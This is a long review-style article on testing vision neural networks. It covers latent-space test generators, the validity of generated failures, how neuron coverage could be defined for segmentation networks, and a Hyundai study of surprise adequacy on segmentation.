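Changing pixels can't easily give a person glasses or turn a car around, so newer test generators alter the list of numbers from which a generative model produces an image. The set of all such lists is the model's latent space. Small changes to a list usually produce images that still look natural but differ in shape, pose or lighting.

In Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, the seed is a real image, and an encoder turns it into its latent numbers, *z*. Their tool, LATTE, also encodes an image from another class, called the anchor, and moves the seed part of the way towards it:

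new *z* = seed *z* + (*E*/10) × (anchor *z* − seed *z*).

*E* is the number of steps out of ten. LATTE then replaces the result with the nearest entries in a fixed table of codes that the model learned in training, and decodes those entries into an image. This replacement helps keep the image plausible. Using many anchors moves the same seed in many directions. Duan and colleagues found that the image increasingly resembled the anchor when *E* was above 5, so they made 5 the limit.

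An experiment compared LATTE with two earlier latent-space generators, Mimicry and SINVAD, using the same 100 seeds and the same number of tests per seed. A failure was any image that received a different label from its seed. On the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50, LATTE produced 6,284 failures, Mimicry 5,429 and SINVAD 815. LATTE was also the fastest, taking 51 seconds compared with 198 for Mimicry and 72 for SINVAD, because it makes each image in one step instead of refining it repeatedly.

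Moving a picture of a 9 towards an 8 may turn it into an 8. A classifier that then answers "8" is right, but the oracle counts a failure. Duan and colleagues accept that a changed prediction is not definitely an error. To check that the images stayed close to their seeds, they measured the distance between each image and its seed in the features of DINOv2, a separate vision network. On ImageNet, the average distance was 0.066 for LATTE and 0.114 for Mimicry, where 0 means identical features. This is useful evidence that LATTE changes images less than Mimicry does, but it doesn't show whether a particular 9 is still a 9, since one short stroke can turn a 9 into an 8.

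In LATTE's results, two classifiers disagreed on 4,991 of 10,000 generated images of house numbers, although each was about 96% accurate on ordinary test images. Some of these images may reveal real weaknesses, but others may be so ambiguous that people would disagree too.

Detect, a tool from Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, deals with the problem more directly by changing one feature at a time. It uses StyleGAN, a GAN with 9,088 separate controls, some of which affect recognisable features such as glasses, eyebrows or lighting. To test a network that detects glasses, Detect works as follows:

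1. Generate a random face, and use gradients to find the controls that most affect the network's score for "glasses".
2. Move each of these controls separately, and keep those that change the score by more than 40%.
3. Show a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, the images before and after the change, and ask whether the glasses themselves changed.
4. If they didn't, report that the network relies on an irrelevant feature. If they did, adjust the control until the network only just changes its answer, and have the vision-language model label the new image.

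Chen and colleagues applied this to two glasses detectors that were both more than 99% accurate on ordinary test photographs. For a fully trained ResNet-50, 86 of the 415 influential changes they analysed had nothing to do with glasses. For a transformer in which they had trained only the last layers, 113 of 168 were unrelated to glasses. Accuracy on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this difference. However, a drop in the score is less serious than a wrong label, and many of these images may still have been labelled correctly.

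Chen and colleagues also tested a classifier for 78 dog breeds and a car detector, using a version of Detect without the vision-language model. For the cars, Detect took about 3 seconds per image, compared with 51 for Mimicry. Its images also kept more of the original structure, with a similarity of 0.76 compared with 0.33 for Mimicry (1 means identical). However, Mimicry came closer to the point where the detector changes its answer. They think the detector may be too robust for changes to a single feature to alter its answer.

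### Failures on invalid images

A test image is valid if it could occur in the real world and its ground truth is still correct. A failure count includes errors on invalid images too, so it means little unless the tester knows what share of the failures is valid. Suppose one generator produces 1,000 failures, of which 30% are on valid images, and another produces 400, of which 90% are. The second has found 360 usable failures and the first only 300. A tester who had only the totals would choose the wrong generator, and one who tuned a generator to raise its total might only make it produce more images whose labels are no longer correct.

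DeepTest reports one of the few such rates. Tian and colleagues checked the 6,339 reported failures by hand and counted 130 false alarms, or about 2%. The true share of invalid images is probably higher, because they were judging their own tool and looking for cases where the network's output was safe, not for images that a camera could not have recorded. DeepTest's settings included enlarging an image by a factor of six, and its test images included some of the white scenes that Harel-Canada and colleagues found.

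For single changes such as blur or rotation, Tian and colleagues also used an automatic filter. It removed any setting, such as a rotation of 30°, at which the network's average error was much higher than on the original images. This removes many images whose correct steering angle has changed, but it can also hide a serious weakness. If a network steered badly on every slightly blurred image, the filter would remove all of those failures from the count.

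Another way to validate images automatically is to measure their distance from the training data. Zhang and colleagues built such a check into DeepRoad to stop a car from steering itself in conditions it had not been trained for. In a test on real photographs, with a threshold of 2.5, the check rejected all the rainy scenes, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. That may be sensible for a car trained only in sunshine, but a tester who used the same check to screen generated images would discard realistic images of rain and snow along with the badly generated ones.

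Vision-language models may be better validators because they can judge what a picture shows. Chen and colleagues compared seven of them with people on 1,069 questions answered by 69 participants. In labeling the generated images, six of the seven agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. Deciding whether a change was relevant to the task was harder. The best choice overall was a fairly small model, so checking every image is practical. Most of the questions were about faces, however, and a street scene with a half-hidden pedestrian is harder to judge.

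Multimodal language models can also make the changes themselves, from an instruction such as "change the background to a library". In *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had 20 doctoral students judge the results of ten kinds of change on whether each image made sense, matched the instruction, and kept everything else the same. The models did well at replacing one thing with another, but none of them could rotate an image, which DeepTest does with a simple formula. Newer models may have overcome this. Wang and colleagues also found that the usual automatic validity scores were less suited to these images than to older kinds of change. Those scores include the Inception Score and FID, which rate a whole set of images, so a tester can't use them to find which images no longer match their labels.

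## Can structural coverage be applied to a segmentation network?

Several generators, including DeepTest and DeepHunter, use coverage to decide which altered images to keep. To use them as designed on a segmentation network, a tester has to measure that network's coverage. Coverage is easy to calculate, because the criteria need only activations, which every network has. The result is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on whether the map of activations from one filter, called a channel, counts as one neuron or as thousands.

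### What the published tools count

MindArmour, a testing tool for Huawei's MindSpore software, treats each channel as one neuron. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.fuzz_testing.model_coverage_metrics* averages each channel over its height and width to get one value per image. For criteria that use training ranges, the code takes the same average before recording each neuron's highest and lowest values. According to *Neuron Coverage for Deep Learning Networks*, a copy of the tool's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a MATLAB tool based on DeepXplore also averages over positions, after rescaling the activations.

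The neuron counts in older papers also fit this choice. Ma and colleagues gave ResNet-50 94,059 neurons, although its first layer alone produces 64 maps of 112 by 112 activations, or 802,816 numbers. They can't have counted positions separately. Adding up the channels in the network's design gives exactly their figure, but only if each channel counts again after every operation:

- 26,560 after the convolutions
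- 26,560 after the steps that normalise the results
- 22,720 after ReLU
- 15,104 after the additions where shortcuts rejoin the main path
- 3,115 in the padding, pooling and final layers.

The "neurons" of ResNet-50 are therefore mostly the same channels at different stages of the calculation.

### One pedestrian, four definitions

Averaging each feature map makes sense for a classifier like ResNet-50, whose last feature maps have only 7 by 7 positions and are averaged by the network before it computes the class scores. A segmentation network makes a separate prediction for each position, so an average over the whole map can hide what determines its output.

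Suppose the layer behind Hyundai's 64 by 42 map (2,688 positions, each representing 8 by 8 pixels) has 256 channels, and one of them responds only to people. A pedestrian 16 pixels wide and 40 pixels high fills 2 by 5 positions. The channel has an activation of 5 at those ten positions and 0 everywhere else. The table applies four definitions to this hypothetical case, so its figures are calculated, not measured on Hyundai's network.

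| Definition of a neuron | Neurons in the layer | Result for the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| A channel, scored by its average | 256 | 0.019 |
| A channel, active if more than half its positions are positive | 256 | inactive |
| A channel, scored by its maximum | 256 | 5 |
| Each position in each channel | 688,128 | 5 at ten neurons |

With averaging, the pedestrian has little effect, because 50/2,688 is only 0.019. To exceed a threshold of 0.75, people would have to fill 404 positions, or 15% of the image. If the tool first rescales the layer so that its highest activation is 1, the ten positions contribute at most 10/2,688, or 0.004. A tester could add hundreds of pictures of distant pedestrians without covering the channel. A threshold of zero avoids this problem, because after ReLU a single active position makes the average positive. But with that threshold, neuron coverage tends to reach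 its maximum after a few images.

Criteria based on training ranges have the same weakness. Suppose the channel's average ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 during training. An extreme activation of 100 at one position would raise the average by only 0.037, which would usually leave it within that range, so boundary coverage would miss it. K-multisection coverage with 1,000 sections would register the pedestrian, but an activation of 0.019 at every position would change the average by the same amount as the pedestrian does. The score would therefore be the same for a person and for a faint response across the whole scene.

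The second definition in the table comes from Filter Coverage, a criterion in the survey by Guo and colleagues. Under this definition, a channel on this map counts as active only if it has positive activations at more than 1,344 positions. Road takes up 36.6% of Cityscapes pixels, so even a channel that responded to all of the road and nothing else would be inactive in a typical scene.

Taking the maximum solves the problem of small objects, but coverage then rises too quickly. People appear in 78.5% of Cityscapes images, so three randomly chosen images have about a 99% chance of including at least one person. Stray responses also count, so if a channel exceeded the threshold by chance at one position in a thousand, 93% of images would cover it. The real figure would be lower, because this calculation treats neighbouring positions as independent when they are not. Still, a single busy street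 scene could plausibly cover most channels. A tester relying on coverage would then have no reason to add an image of a person half hidden by a parked car.

Counting each position separately has the opposite problem. The layer has 256 × 2,688 = 688,128 neurons, many of which detect the same feature in different places. If the pedestrian moves eight pixels to the right, the image covers five new neurons. Some of this variation is worth testing, because a network may perform worse near the edge of the image or where people rarely stand. But full coverage would require the person channel to be active at every position, including in the sky, which a set of valid street images is unlikely to achieve.

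The number of neurons also makes some criteria impractical:

- **Top-k coverage:** with *k* = 3, each image covers at most three neurons in the layer, so 1,000 images can cover no more than 0.4% of it.
- **k-multisection coverage:** with 1,000 sections per neuron, this one layer needs 688 million entries.
- **NeuraL Coverage:** as Kim, Humbatova and colleagues explain, it uses a matrix with a row and a column for every neuron. That makes about 470 billion entries, or 1.9 terabytes at four bytes each. With 256 neurons, the matrix has 65,536.
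- **The MC/DC variants:** two layers of this size would also form about 470 billion pairs of neurons. Yet a filter three positions wide and three high connects each neuron to at most 2,304 neurons in the layer before, so more than 99% of the pairs have no direct connection.

Some researchers have used the channel as the unit from the start. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) argues that neuron coverage can't detect the feature maps that cause faults, and tests the maps instead. *Testing the Channels of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) adapts boundary coverage to channels and generates images designed to affect particular ones. On a public driving network, those images varied in centre-line wear, road texture and colour tone, all of which a carmaker would want to test. But that network produces driving commands rather than a label for each pixel, so the result doesn't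 show how to summarise a channel for segmentation.

Of the four definitions, the maximum is probably the best starting point for finding small objects that the tests have missed altogether, but it's a poor basis for deciding when to stop testing. A tester who reports a coverage figure for a segmentation network should specify the definition, since the same images could score close to 0% or 100% depending on which one is used.

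### Coverage by class

A tester could try to recover some detail by measuring coverage separately for each class. One possible definition uses only the positions that the network assigns to class *c*:

coverage of *c* = (channels that exceed *t* at one or more positions assigned to *c*) / (all channels).

This could show, for example, that the tests activate 200 of the 256 channels on roads but only 40 on people. The comparison would be unfair, though, because the classes differ so much in size. With the Cityscapes shares, an average image would have about 984 road positions, 34 person positions and 5 traffic-light positions on this map. Over 1,000 images, a channel would have about 984,000 chances to exceed the threshold on roads and about 5,100 on traffic lights. The tester could sample equal numbers of positions from each class, but equal numbers of objects would be better because neighbouring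 positions on one large object are nearly identical.

Missed objects are a more serious problem. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, the pedestrian's activations count towards the coverage of road, and the coverage of people doesn't change. The activations may even raise the coverage of road, because they are unusual for that class. Using the ground truth instead of the network's labels would fix this, but the tester would then have to label every image, and the main advantage of coverage is that it doesn't need labels.

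Criteria based on outputs don't require defining a neuron. Guo and colleagues describe two tools, LV-CIT and ATOM, for classifiers that can give one image several labels. Both count the label combinations in the tests. For the 19 Cityscapes classes, a tester could count how many of the 171 possible pairs appear together in at least one image. This would identify obvious gaps, such as having no scene with both a cyclist and a train, but it wouldn't show whether the network handles the combination correctly.

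### Skip connections and transformers

Segmentation networks often also use early layers directly, through links called skip connections. Adding up coverage over the whole network then gives some layers far more weight than others. An early layer at half the resolution of Hyundai's images would have 256 by 168 positions. With 64 channels, it would have 2.75 million neurons if each position in each channel counted as one, four times as many as the deeper layer in the example. If each channel counted as one neuron instead, the deeper layer would have four times as many as the early one. Reporting coverage separately for each layer avoids this uneven weighting.

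Skip connections can also cause double counting. If a network copies an early feature map into a later layer, a tool that examines both layers counts the same activations twice. Skip connections create a different problem for criteria that compare adjacent layers, because a neuron may change in response to information that bypassed the previous layer. A tester who looks only at that layer would miss the cause.

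In a transformer, it is again unclear what should count as a unit. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and calculates a list of features for each one. It also calculates attention weights, which determine how much each patch uses information from the others. Guo and colleagues list only one coverage criterion for transformers, MNCOVER, and it is for networks that process text.

Existing tools could produce misleading coverage figures if used without changes. MindArmour's code averages a layer's output over every dimension after the second. Convolutional layers order their output as image, channel, height, width, so this leaves one value per channel. Many transformer layers use the order image, patch, feature, so the code would average over the features and leave one value per patch. The program could still report a percentage, but each "neuron" would be a place in the image.

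Attention weights don't suit the usual thresholds either. With 2,688 patches, each patch has 2,688 weights that add up to 1, so at most one of them can exceed 0.75. One attention calculation produces 7.2 million weights in total. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) compares the criteria by their memory and computing needs to select feasible ones, and a study of large segmentation transformers would have to do the same.

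### The nearest experiment: a person detector

The closest published experiment concerns object detection, which resembles segmentation in that an image can contain many objects and an output can be partly right. In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) tested YOLOv3, a convolutional network that draws boxes around objects. They used images of crowded indoor and outdoor scenes from the CrowdHuman dataset: about 10,000 to train the detector, another 5,000 to find bugs, and 4,370 to evaluate it.

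They measured performance with mean average precision (mAP), which falls when the detector misses people or draws false boxes. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. An altered image was a bug if

mAP(altered image) / mAP(original image) ≤ *α*,

with *α* set to 0.6 or 0.3. For example, a fall from 80% to 40% gives a ratio of 0.5, which is a bug at the first setting but not at the second. In some runs, the altered image also had to have higher coverage than the original. The researchers tried neuron coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, and the last two combined.

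The natural alterations included changes to brightness, contrast and sharpness, horizontal flips, and shifts of up to two pixels. The program checked that the scene was still recognisable, then rescaled and cropped the image. Separate runs used an adversarial attack that makes the detector draw many false boxes. For each kind of alteration, the researchers retrained eight detectors on bugs that met a coverage condition and two on bugs found without one. The table shows the average relative improvement in detection scores. The corrupted images had simulated damage such as noise or bad weather.

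| Bugs used for retraining | Test images | With coverage condition | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Unaltered | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural | Corrupted | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Natural | Adversarial | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial | Unaltered | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial | Corrupted | 35.9% | 36.4% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 63.5% | 67.2% |

These are relative gains, although the paper's introduction calls them percentage points. On unaltered images, a 26% improvement raises mAP from 43.5% to about 55%.

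Pavlitskaya and colleagues found no evidence that coverage helped. Detectors retrained without coverage improved more in five of the six comparisons, but the differences are too small to show that coverage did harm. The two detectors retrained on natural bugs without coverage differed only in *α*, yet one improved by 58.3% on adversarial images and the other by 68.6%. That gap, whether due to *α* or chance, is larger than the differences between retraining with and without coverage.

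The comparison may also be slightly unfair to coverage. An extra condition can only reduce the number of bugs in a given sample, so the detectors retrained under that condition may have had fewer new images to learn from. Retraining each detector on the same number of new images would be a better test. Some of the improvement probably has nothing to do with bugs, because the program also retrained the detector on the original version of each altered image, and those scenes were new to it.

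The coverage figures are also discouraging. At a threshold of 0.5, the unaltered test images covered 56.4% of neurons and the corrupted ones 56.1%, even though corruption lowered the detection score from 43.5% to 25.3%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduced coverage by the unaltered images to 2.6%. The paper doesn't specify what counts as a neuron in a feature map, so another team couldn't be sure of reproducing these percentages.

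The bug definition would need to change for segmentation. If a network labelled 19 classes equally well and its IoU for one of them fell to zero, its mean IoU would still be 95% of what it was, which wouldn't count as a bug with *α* at 0.6. A tester would have to apply the ratio to each class separately.

### Which tasks the evidence covers

Guo and colleagues survey 36 fuzzing methods that use coverage. Researchers tried about 29 of them on image classification and about six on autonomous driving. The driving methods include DeepTest and TACTIC, which searches for weather and lighting that cause large changes in steering angle. Other tasks include speech recognition, malware detection and playing games. The survey lists none of the methods as tried on object detection or segmentation. It cites Hyundai's segmentation study, but for surprise adequacy, which the study calculated from activations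 matched to individual pixels.

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes structural coverage as widely used for testing perception, but it mentions segmentation as a target of adversarial attacks. The survey leaves out the person-detection experiment, so it isn't a complete record. Studies that directly compare structural coverage with a segmentation network's errors are hard to find and may not exist.

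A first study wouldn't need new labels. Researchers could draw many sets of equal size from labelled Cityscapes images that the network hadn't trained on, calculate each set's coverage under each definition of a neuron, and check whether the network missed more people and traffic lights in the sets with higher coverage. The sets would need to contain similar numbers of people and traffic lights, because busy scenes could otherwise raise both coverage and the number of errors.

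## What happened when surprise adequacy was tried on a carmaker's segmentation network?

Unlike structural coverage, surprise adequacy has been compared with a segmentation network's errors in a published study. Kim and colleagues did this in 2020 with the Hyundai network that has the 64 by 42 internal map. The company's research and development division had trained the network for a driving module still in development. Three of the four authors worked at universities, KAIST in South Korea and Chalmers in Sweden. The fourth worked at Hyundai, which also helped to fund the research. The researchers wanted to know whether the network did worse on surprising images and, if so, whether the company could save money by labelling only those.

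### What the labels cost

Hyundai's labelling costs are confidential, so Kim and colleagues used Google Cloud's public prices to illustrate the expense. Google charged $0.87 for each segment that one worker outlined, and slightly less after the first 50,000 in a month. A typical Hyundai image had five to ten segments. If three workers labelled each image to guard against mistakes, they would produce 15 to 30 outlines, which would cost about $13 to $26.

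Labelling every frame of video at 24 frames a second would cost roughly $300 to $600 per second, though no company needs to do this because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. At the same price per image, labelling the first batch of 18,735 images would have cost about $240,000 to $480,000.

Manual labels are still slow to make. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) budgets 150 hours for fine labels on 100 images and 11.6 hours for coarse labels. The budget for fine labels works out to 90 minutes per image, the same time the Cityscapes team reported ten years earlier.

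### Fisheye images and fourteen classes

The images were video frames from wide-angle fisheye cameras on a data-collection vehicle. The first batch had 16,549 training images and 2,186 test images. A later, separate recording campaign supplied 60,532 more for training and 10,000 for testing. People had labelled all of the images, so the researchers could check every prediction they made from surprise alone.

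The first batch had 12 classes: road, vehicles, three colours of lane line, five kinds of road marking (arrows, shapes, characters, numbers and crosses), toll-gate markings, and "void" for everything outside the road. The second batch added vehicle wheels and roadside structures. Kim and colleagues analysed the lane lines as one group and the five kinds of road marking as another. They left out toll-gate markings, which appeared in only 32 test images.

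None of the classes covers people, cyclists or traffic lights, so the study can't show whether surprise would help a tester find a missed pedestrian.

### Giving every pixel a trace

To sort the training traces by class, Kim and colleagues had to match labels for 512 by 336 pixels to features for only 64 by 42 positions.

The network normally enlarges its class scores, but for these measurements the researchers used the same upsampling algorithm to enlarge the features instead. Each of the 172,032 pixels then had a label and its own list of features, which served as its activation trace.

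*Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) had dealt with the same size mismatch by shrinking the labels to fit the feature map, which avoids inventing traces for places where the network computed none. But a lane line two pixels wide can vanish when the label image shrinks by a factor of eight, and three of Hyundai's classes were lane lines, so enlarging the features instead was a reasonable choice. The 2019 paper also used a separate average trace for each position in the image, because this worked better in its initial tests, whereas Kim and colleagues used one average per class for the whole image. Separate averages might have been worth trying with a fisheye lens, which distorts objects more towards the edges.

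Enlarging the features doesn't add information, because each pixel only gets a copy or a blend of the features at the original 2,688 positions. A vehicle that covers 1,000 pixels has 1,000 traces, but they come from about 16 positions.

### From pixels to a score for the image

Processing every pixel of every training image would have taken too long, so the researchers sampled:

1. They picked 10,000 training images at random and took 100 pixels of each class that appeared in each image. This produced between 265,000 and one million traces per class.
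2. They picked 10,000 of these traces for each class and used them to build two models of the class, one for likelihood-based surprise (LSA) and one for the Mahalanobis version (MDSA).
3. For a new image, they ran the network, sampled 1,000 pixels from each class it had predicted, and scored those pixels against the model of that class.
4. They averaged the pixel scores to get one surprise score per class for the image. For a group such as lane lines, they put the scores of the different classes on a common scale before averaging them.

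The second step also limits the harm from copied features, because the 10,000 traces include at most about four pixels per image on average.

MDSA was much faster than LSA, processing 54,980 pixels a second compared with about 249. At those speeds, scoring every pixel of one image takes about 3 seconds with MDSA and 11.5 minutes with LSA.

Sampling reduces both times. An image with five predicted classes needs scores for 5,000 pixels, which takes 20 seconds with LSA and a tenth of a second with MDSA. Scoring all 70,532 images in the second batch would take about 16 days with LSA and less than two hours with MDSA. Part of LSA's slowness was avoidable, because new images don't need to be matched to labels. A tester could score the 2,688 original positions directly, and LSA would finish a whole image in 11 seconds.

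Averaging is the weakest step for finding missed objects. Suppose the network labels 60,000 pixels as road, but 500 of them belong to a car that it missed completely. A sample of 1,000 of these pixels would include about eight from the car. If ordinary road pixels score 2 and the car's pixels score 10, the road's average rises only from 2.00 to 2.07. The vehicle class gets no score because the network predicted no vehicle pixels.

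A person might still notice the car in the video display that Kim and colleagues also built. It shows the camera image, the network's segmentation and a heat map of surprise side by side, and 500 bright pixels in the middle of a road would stand out. The researchers describe the average as a simplification for immediate industrial use and suggest that future work look at how the scores are distributed within an image.

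### Were surprising images segmented worse?

The researchers first compared each test image's surprise score with its IoU, class by class. They used rank correlation, so −1 would mean that a more surprising image always had a lower IoU.

| Class or group | Test images | Correlation with LSA | Correlation with MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2,186 | −0.715 | −0.718 |
| Vehicles | 972 | −0.639 | −0.556 |
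| Road markings | 1,022 | −0.592 | −0.608 |
| Lane lines | 2,169 | −0.500 | −0.456 |
| Void | 1,058 | −0.214 | −0.224 |

Surprise predicts segmentation quality fairly well for every class except void, where Kim and colleagues had expected a weak result. Void covers everything outside the road and has no consistent appearance, so an activation trace can't be very unusual for it.

They concluded that MDSA can replace LSA, since the correlation between the two scores was above 0.98 in every class. This is clearly right for road and road markings. For vehicles, MDSA, the faster measure, lost some accuracy, and a correlation of −0.556 means that surprise accounts for only about 31% of the variation in how images rank by IoU. Surprise can therefore sort a large collection of vehicle images roughly, but it isn't reliable enough to judge a single image.

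All the correlations were statistically significant, some by a very large margin. These margins are exaggerated because the significance test assumes that the images are independent, and video frames from the same drive are not. The correlations themselves may also be overstated if frames from one drive ended up in both the training and test sets. The paper doesn't specify how the company divided the frames.

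Object size may explain part of the result for vehicles. A small, distant car tends to have a low IoU because much of it is border, and its few traces may look unusual because they include some of the road around it. If so, counting the pixels the network labels as vehicle might predict IoU nearly as well. The study didn't compare surprise with any other predictor that works without ground-truth labels, such as the network's own confidence, so this explanation remains possible.

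Kim and colleagues also looked at images from the top and bottom 5% of the surprise range. The most surprising images had complicated shadow patterns, several vehicles, or strong headlights at night. The least surprising mostly showed bare road with no vehicles or shadows. Engineers can use the surprising images to decide what to film next, even without labels.

### Leaving half the images unlabelled

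The experiment closest to Hyundai's problem imitated a company that labels only part of its test set. The researchers ranked the images by MDSA, pretended not to have labels for the least surprising ones, and counted the network's segmentation of those as perfect. Then they used the real labels to measure the error this introduced.

On the advice of Hyundai's engineers, the researchers treated an image as a problem for a class only if its IoU for that class fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, they could leave up to half of the images unlabelled, and fewer than 5% of those were problems for vehicles, lane lines or road markings. When they left 40% of the images unlabelled, those images had an average vehicle IoU of almost 0.9.

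These are good results, but a threshold of 0.5 is lenient. A network can reach it by finding only half of a vehicle's pixels, if it labels nothing else as vehicle. The error rate climbs quickly at stricter thresholds. The vertical axis of the study's graphs ends at 20% for a threshold of 0.5, 80% for 0.7, and 100% for 0.8 and 0.9.

The paper doesn't compare surprise with skipping images at random, but its graphs also make that possible. At the end of each graph, where every image is skipped, the error rate is the share of all images below the threshold. Random skipping would give the same rate on average. For a threshold of 0.5, this rate can't be much above 20% for any class and may be far lower. Surprise does better than random skipping, but "under 5%" is less impressive when compared with that baseline.

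Counting skipped images as perfect always makes the network look better than it is. The size of the error is easy to work out:

overstatement = share of images skipped × (1 − their true average IoU).

With 40% of images skipped and an average IoU of 0.9 on those images, the measured vehicle score is too high by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. This error may be tolerable for a rough check during development, but not for deciding which of two similar networks is better, especially since their surprise scores differ and different images would be skipped for each.

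A company could correct most of this error by labelling 100 randomly chosen images from the skipped part, using them to estimate that part's true average, and replacing the 1 with this estimate. It would lose a little of the saving but get a more accurate score. The sample might also reveal a type of failure that surprise doesn't detect.

The saving is probably smaller than it looks, because Kim and colleagues measured it as a percentage of images, but the price in their example is per segment. A busy street has more segments than a bare road. If the skipped half of the images averaged five segments each and the other half averaged ten, skipping them would save only a third of the money.

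It's also unclear whether a single ranking decided which images to skip for all classes. Each surprise score is for one class, so an image might rank low for vehicles and high for lane lines. If each class had its own ranking, only images that ranked low for every class could go completely unlabelled, and these would be fewer than half of the images.

The paper concludes that the saving is 30% to 50%, with negligible effect on accuracy. The lower end seems plausible for routine checks, but only if the company also labels a random sample of what it skips.

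Estimating a network's overall performance may require a different kind of selection. In their 2026 comparison of 15 selection methods, Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy on a small labelled selection with accuracy on the whole test set. Methods that favour varied images came closest, ahead of methods designed to estimate accuracy. The comparison covered only classifiers and steering networks, but the finding should hold for segmentation too, because images chosen for their difficulty are a poor sample for estimating average performance.

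### Nine retrainings

The last experiment tested whether surprising images make better training data. Kim and colleagues trained a base network on 16,750 images from the second batch. They kept the 24,898 images from the rest of the training pool that had more than 1,000 vehicle pixels and ranked them by surprise. They then added images chosen from the top 30% of the ranking, from the bottom 30%, or at random, in three quantities, and trained a new network for each of the nine combinations.

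The table shows the average IoU for vehicle bodies and wheels on the 10,000 test images. The base network scored 0.3831 for bodies and 0.3640 for wheels.

| Images added | High surprise | Low surprise | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,675 | 0.4329 / 0.4175 | 0.4305 / 0.4158 | 0.4246 / 0.4132 |
| 3,375 | 0.4253 / 0.4125 | 0.4397 / 0.4242 | 0.4269 / 0.4160 |
| 5,025 | 0.4392 / 0.4250 | 0.4359 / 0.4217 | 0.4417 / 0.4302 |

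High-surprise images did best only when the fewest images were added, beating low-surprise images by about 0.002 and random ones by less than 0.01. Low-surprise images did best at the middle quantity, by a larger margin, and random images did best at the largest. Averaged over the three quantities, low-surprise images were slightly ahead for both bodies and wheels.

Each figure comes from a single training run, and repeated runs of the same network rarely give identical scores. Doubling the number of high-surprise images lowered the score for vehicle bodies by almost 0.008. The extra images are unlikely to have done harm, so the drop is probably variation between runs. Differences of 0.002 therefore can't mean much.

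Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest that surprise matters more when a company can add only a few images, and that variety among the new images becomes more important than surprise as their number grows. This could be true, but the experiment is too small to support it. Their conclusion that surprise can effectively guide the choice of training images also goes beyond the results. Retraining is difficult to study in any case. Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of error-detection methods stayed largely stable as the number of selected images changed, while the results for retraining fluctuated considerably.

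Every addition, including a random 10%, raised the score for vehicle bodies by at least 0.04. This is the clearest effect in the table, and it doesn't depend on surprise. All of the added images had plenty of vehicle pixels, whereas the base set was a random mixture, so choosing images with vehicles in them may have produced most of the gain. An extra run that added random images, regardless of how many vehicle pixels they had, would have settled this.

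The new network's low base score of 0.38 is another reason for caution, because a method of choosing images might help a good network but not a weak one, or the reverse. In the labelling experiment, the graph of the average shortfall from a perfect IoU ends at 0.4, so the earlier network must have averaged above 0.5 on vehicles. The paper doesn't explain why the new one scored so much lower.

### Later tests and industrial uses

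Hyundai's training and test images came from similar cameras and roads, so the study shows how surprise works on images that resemble the training data. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, who worked at the Swedish engineering company Semcon, Berger and colleagues (2024) looked at what happens when the images differ more. They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on street scenes from other collections.

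Like MDSA, their measure calculates each pixel's Mahalanobis distance from the model of its predicted class, but it uses the network's 19 final class probabilities instead of the features from a deeper layer. Pixels whose distance is above a threshold are rejected, so the vehicle would treat them as unknown. The researchers set a hypothetical safety requirement that the network keep at least half of the pixels with a risk (1 − IoU) of at most 15%.

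The table gives the results for a version of DeepLab, the network that handled unfamiliar scenes best. The third column shows how well distance separated correctly classified pixels from misclassified ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test images | IoU | Separation | Pixels kept at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new German cities | 81% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Karlsruhe | 75% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
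| A2D2, south-east Germany | 69% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57% | 0.69 | 0.1% |

In the new Cityscapes images, rejecting just over 1% of the pixels reduced the risk from 19% to 15%. In the American and Israeli scenes, the network would have had to reject nearly every pixel. On several collections, PSPNet, another of the networks, became less accurate as the threshold got stricter, because filtering by distance removed more correct pixels than wrong ones.

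This is a problem for surprise, which is supposed to be most useful on unfamiliar images. Performance in a moving car may be even worse, because Henriksson and colleagues fitted the range of thresholds to each image separately, which they concede isn't feasible there. But some of the errors may come from the datasets rather than the network. The A2D2 labels divide certain classes more finely than Cityscapes does, and some BDD100K cameras don't face straight ahead. A carmaker that used surprise on its own cameras and labels would avoid both problems, but it would still have to recheck the scores before relying on them in a new country.

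Outside the car industry, a team at the Swedish camera maker Axis Communications compared surprise adequacy with other measures and chose a different one, partly because surprise adequacy didn't scale (Song, Borg and colleagues, 2022). The paper, *Exploring ML testing in practice*, also describes how four researchers and four Axis engineers reviewed 180 studies of machine-learning testing together. The group looked most closely at ways to test a dataset, and found five studies that came close to what the company needed but no perfect match.

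The review's main product counts people in places such as shopping centres and only has to be right on average. According to Song and colleagues, it doesn't matter if the system misses someone in a funny hat. Unusual images are less useful to such a company than to a carmaker, so its experience is weak evidence about driving. The complaint about scale is still relevant to driving, though it applies less to MDSA than to LSA and DSA.

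It is hard to find reports of a carmaker routinely using surprise adequacy, or of anyone repeating the Hyundai study on a second segmentation network. Kim and colleagues noted in their 2023 follow-up that researchers had previously tried MDSA only on the Hyundai network and on language models.

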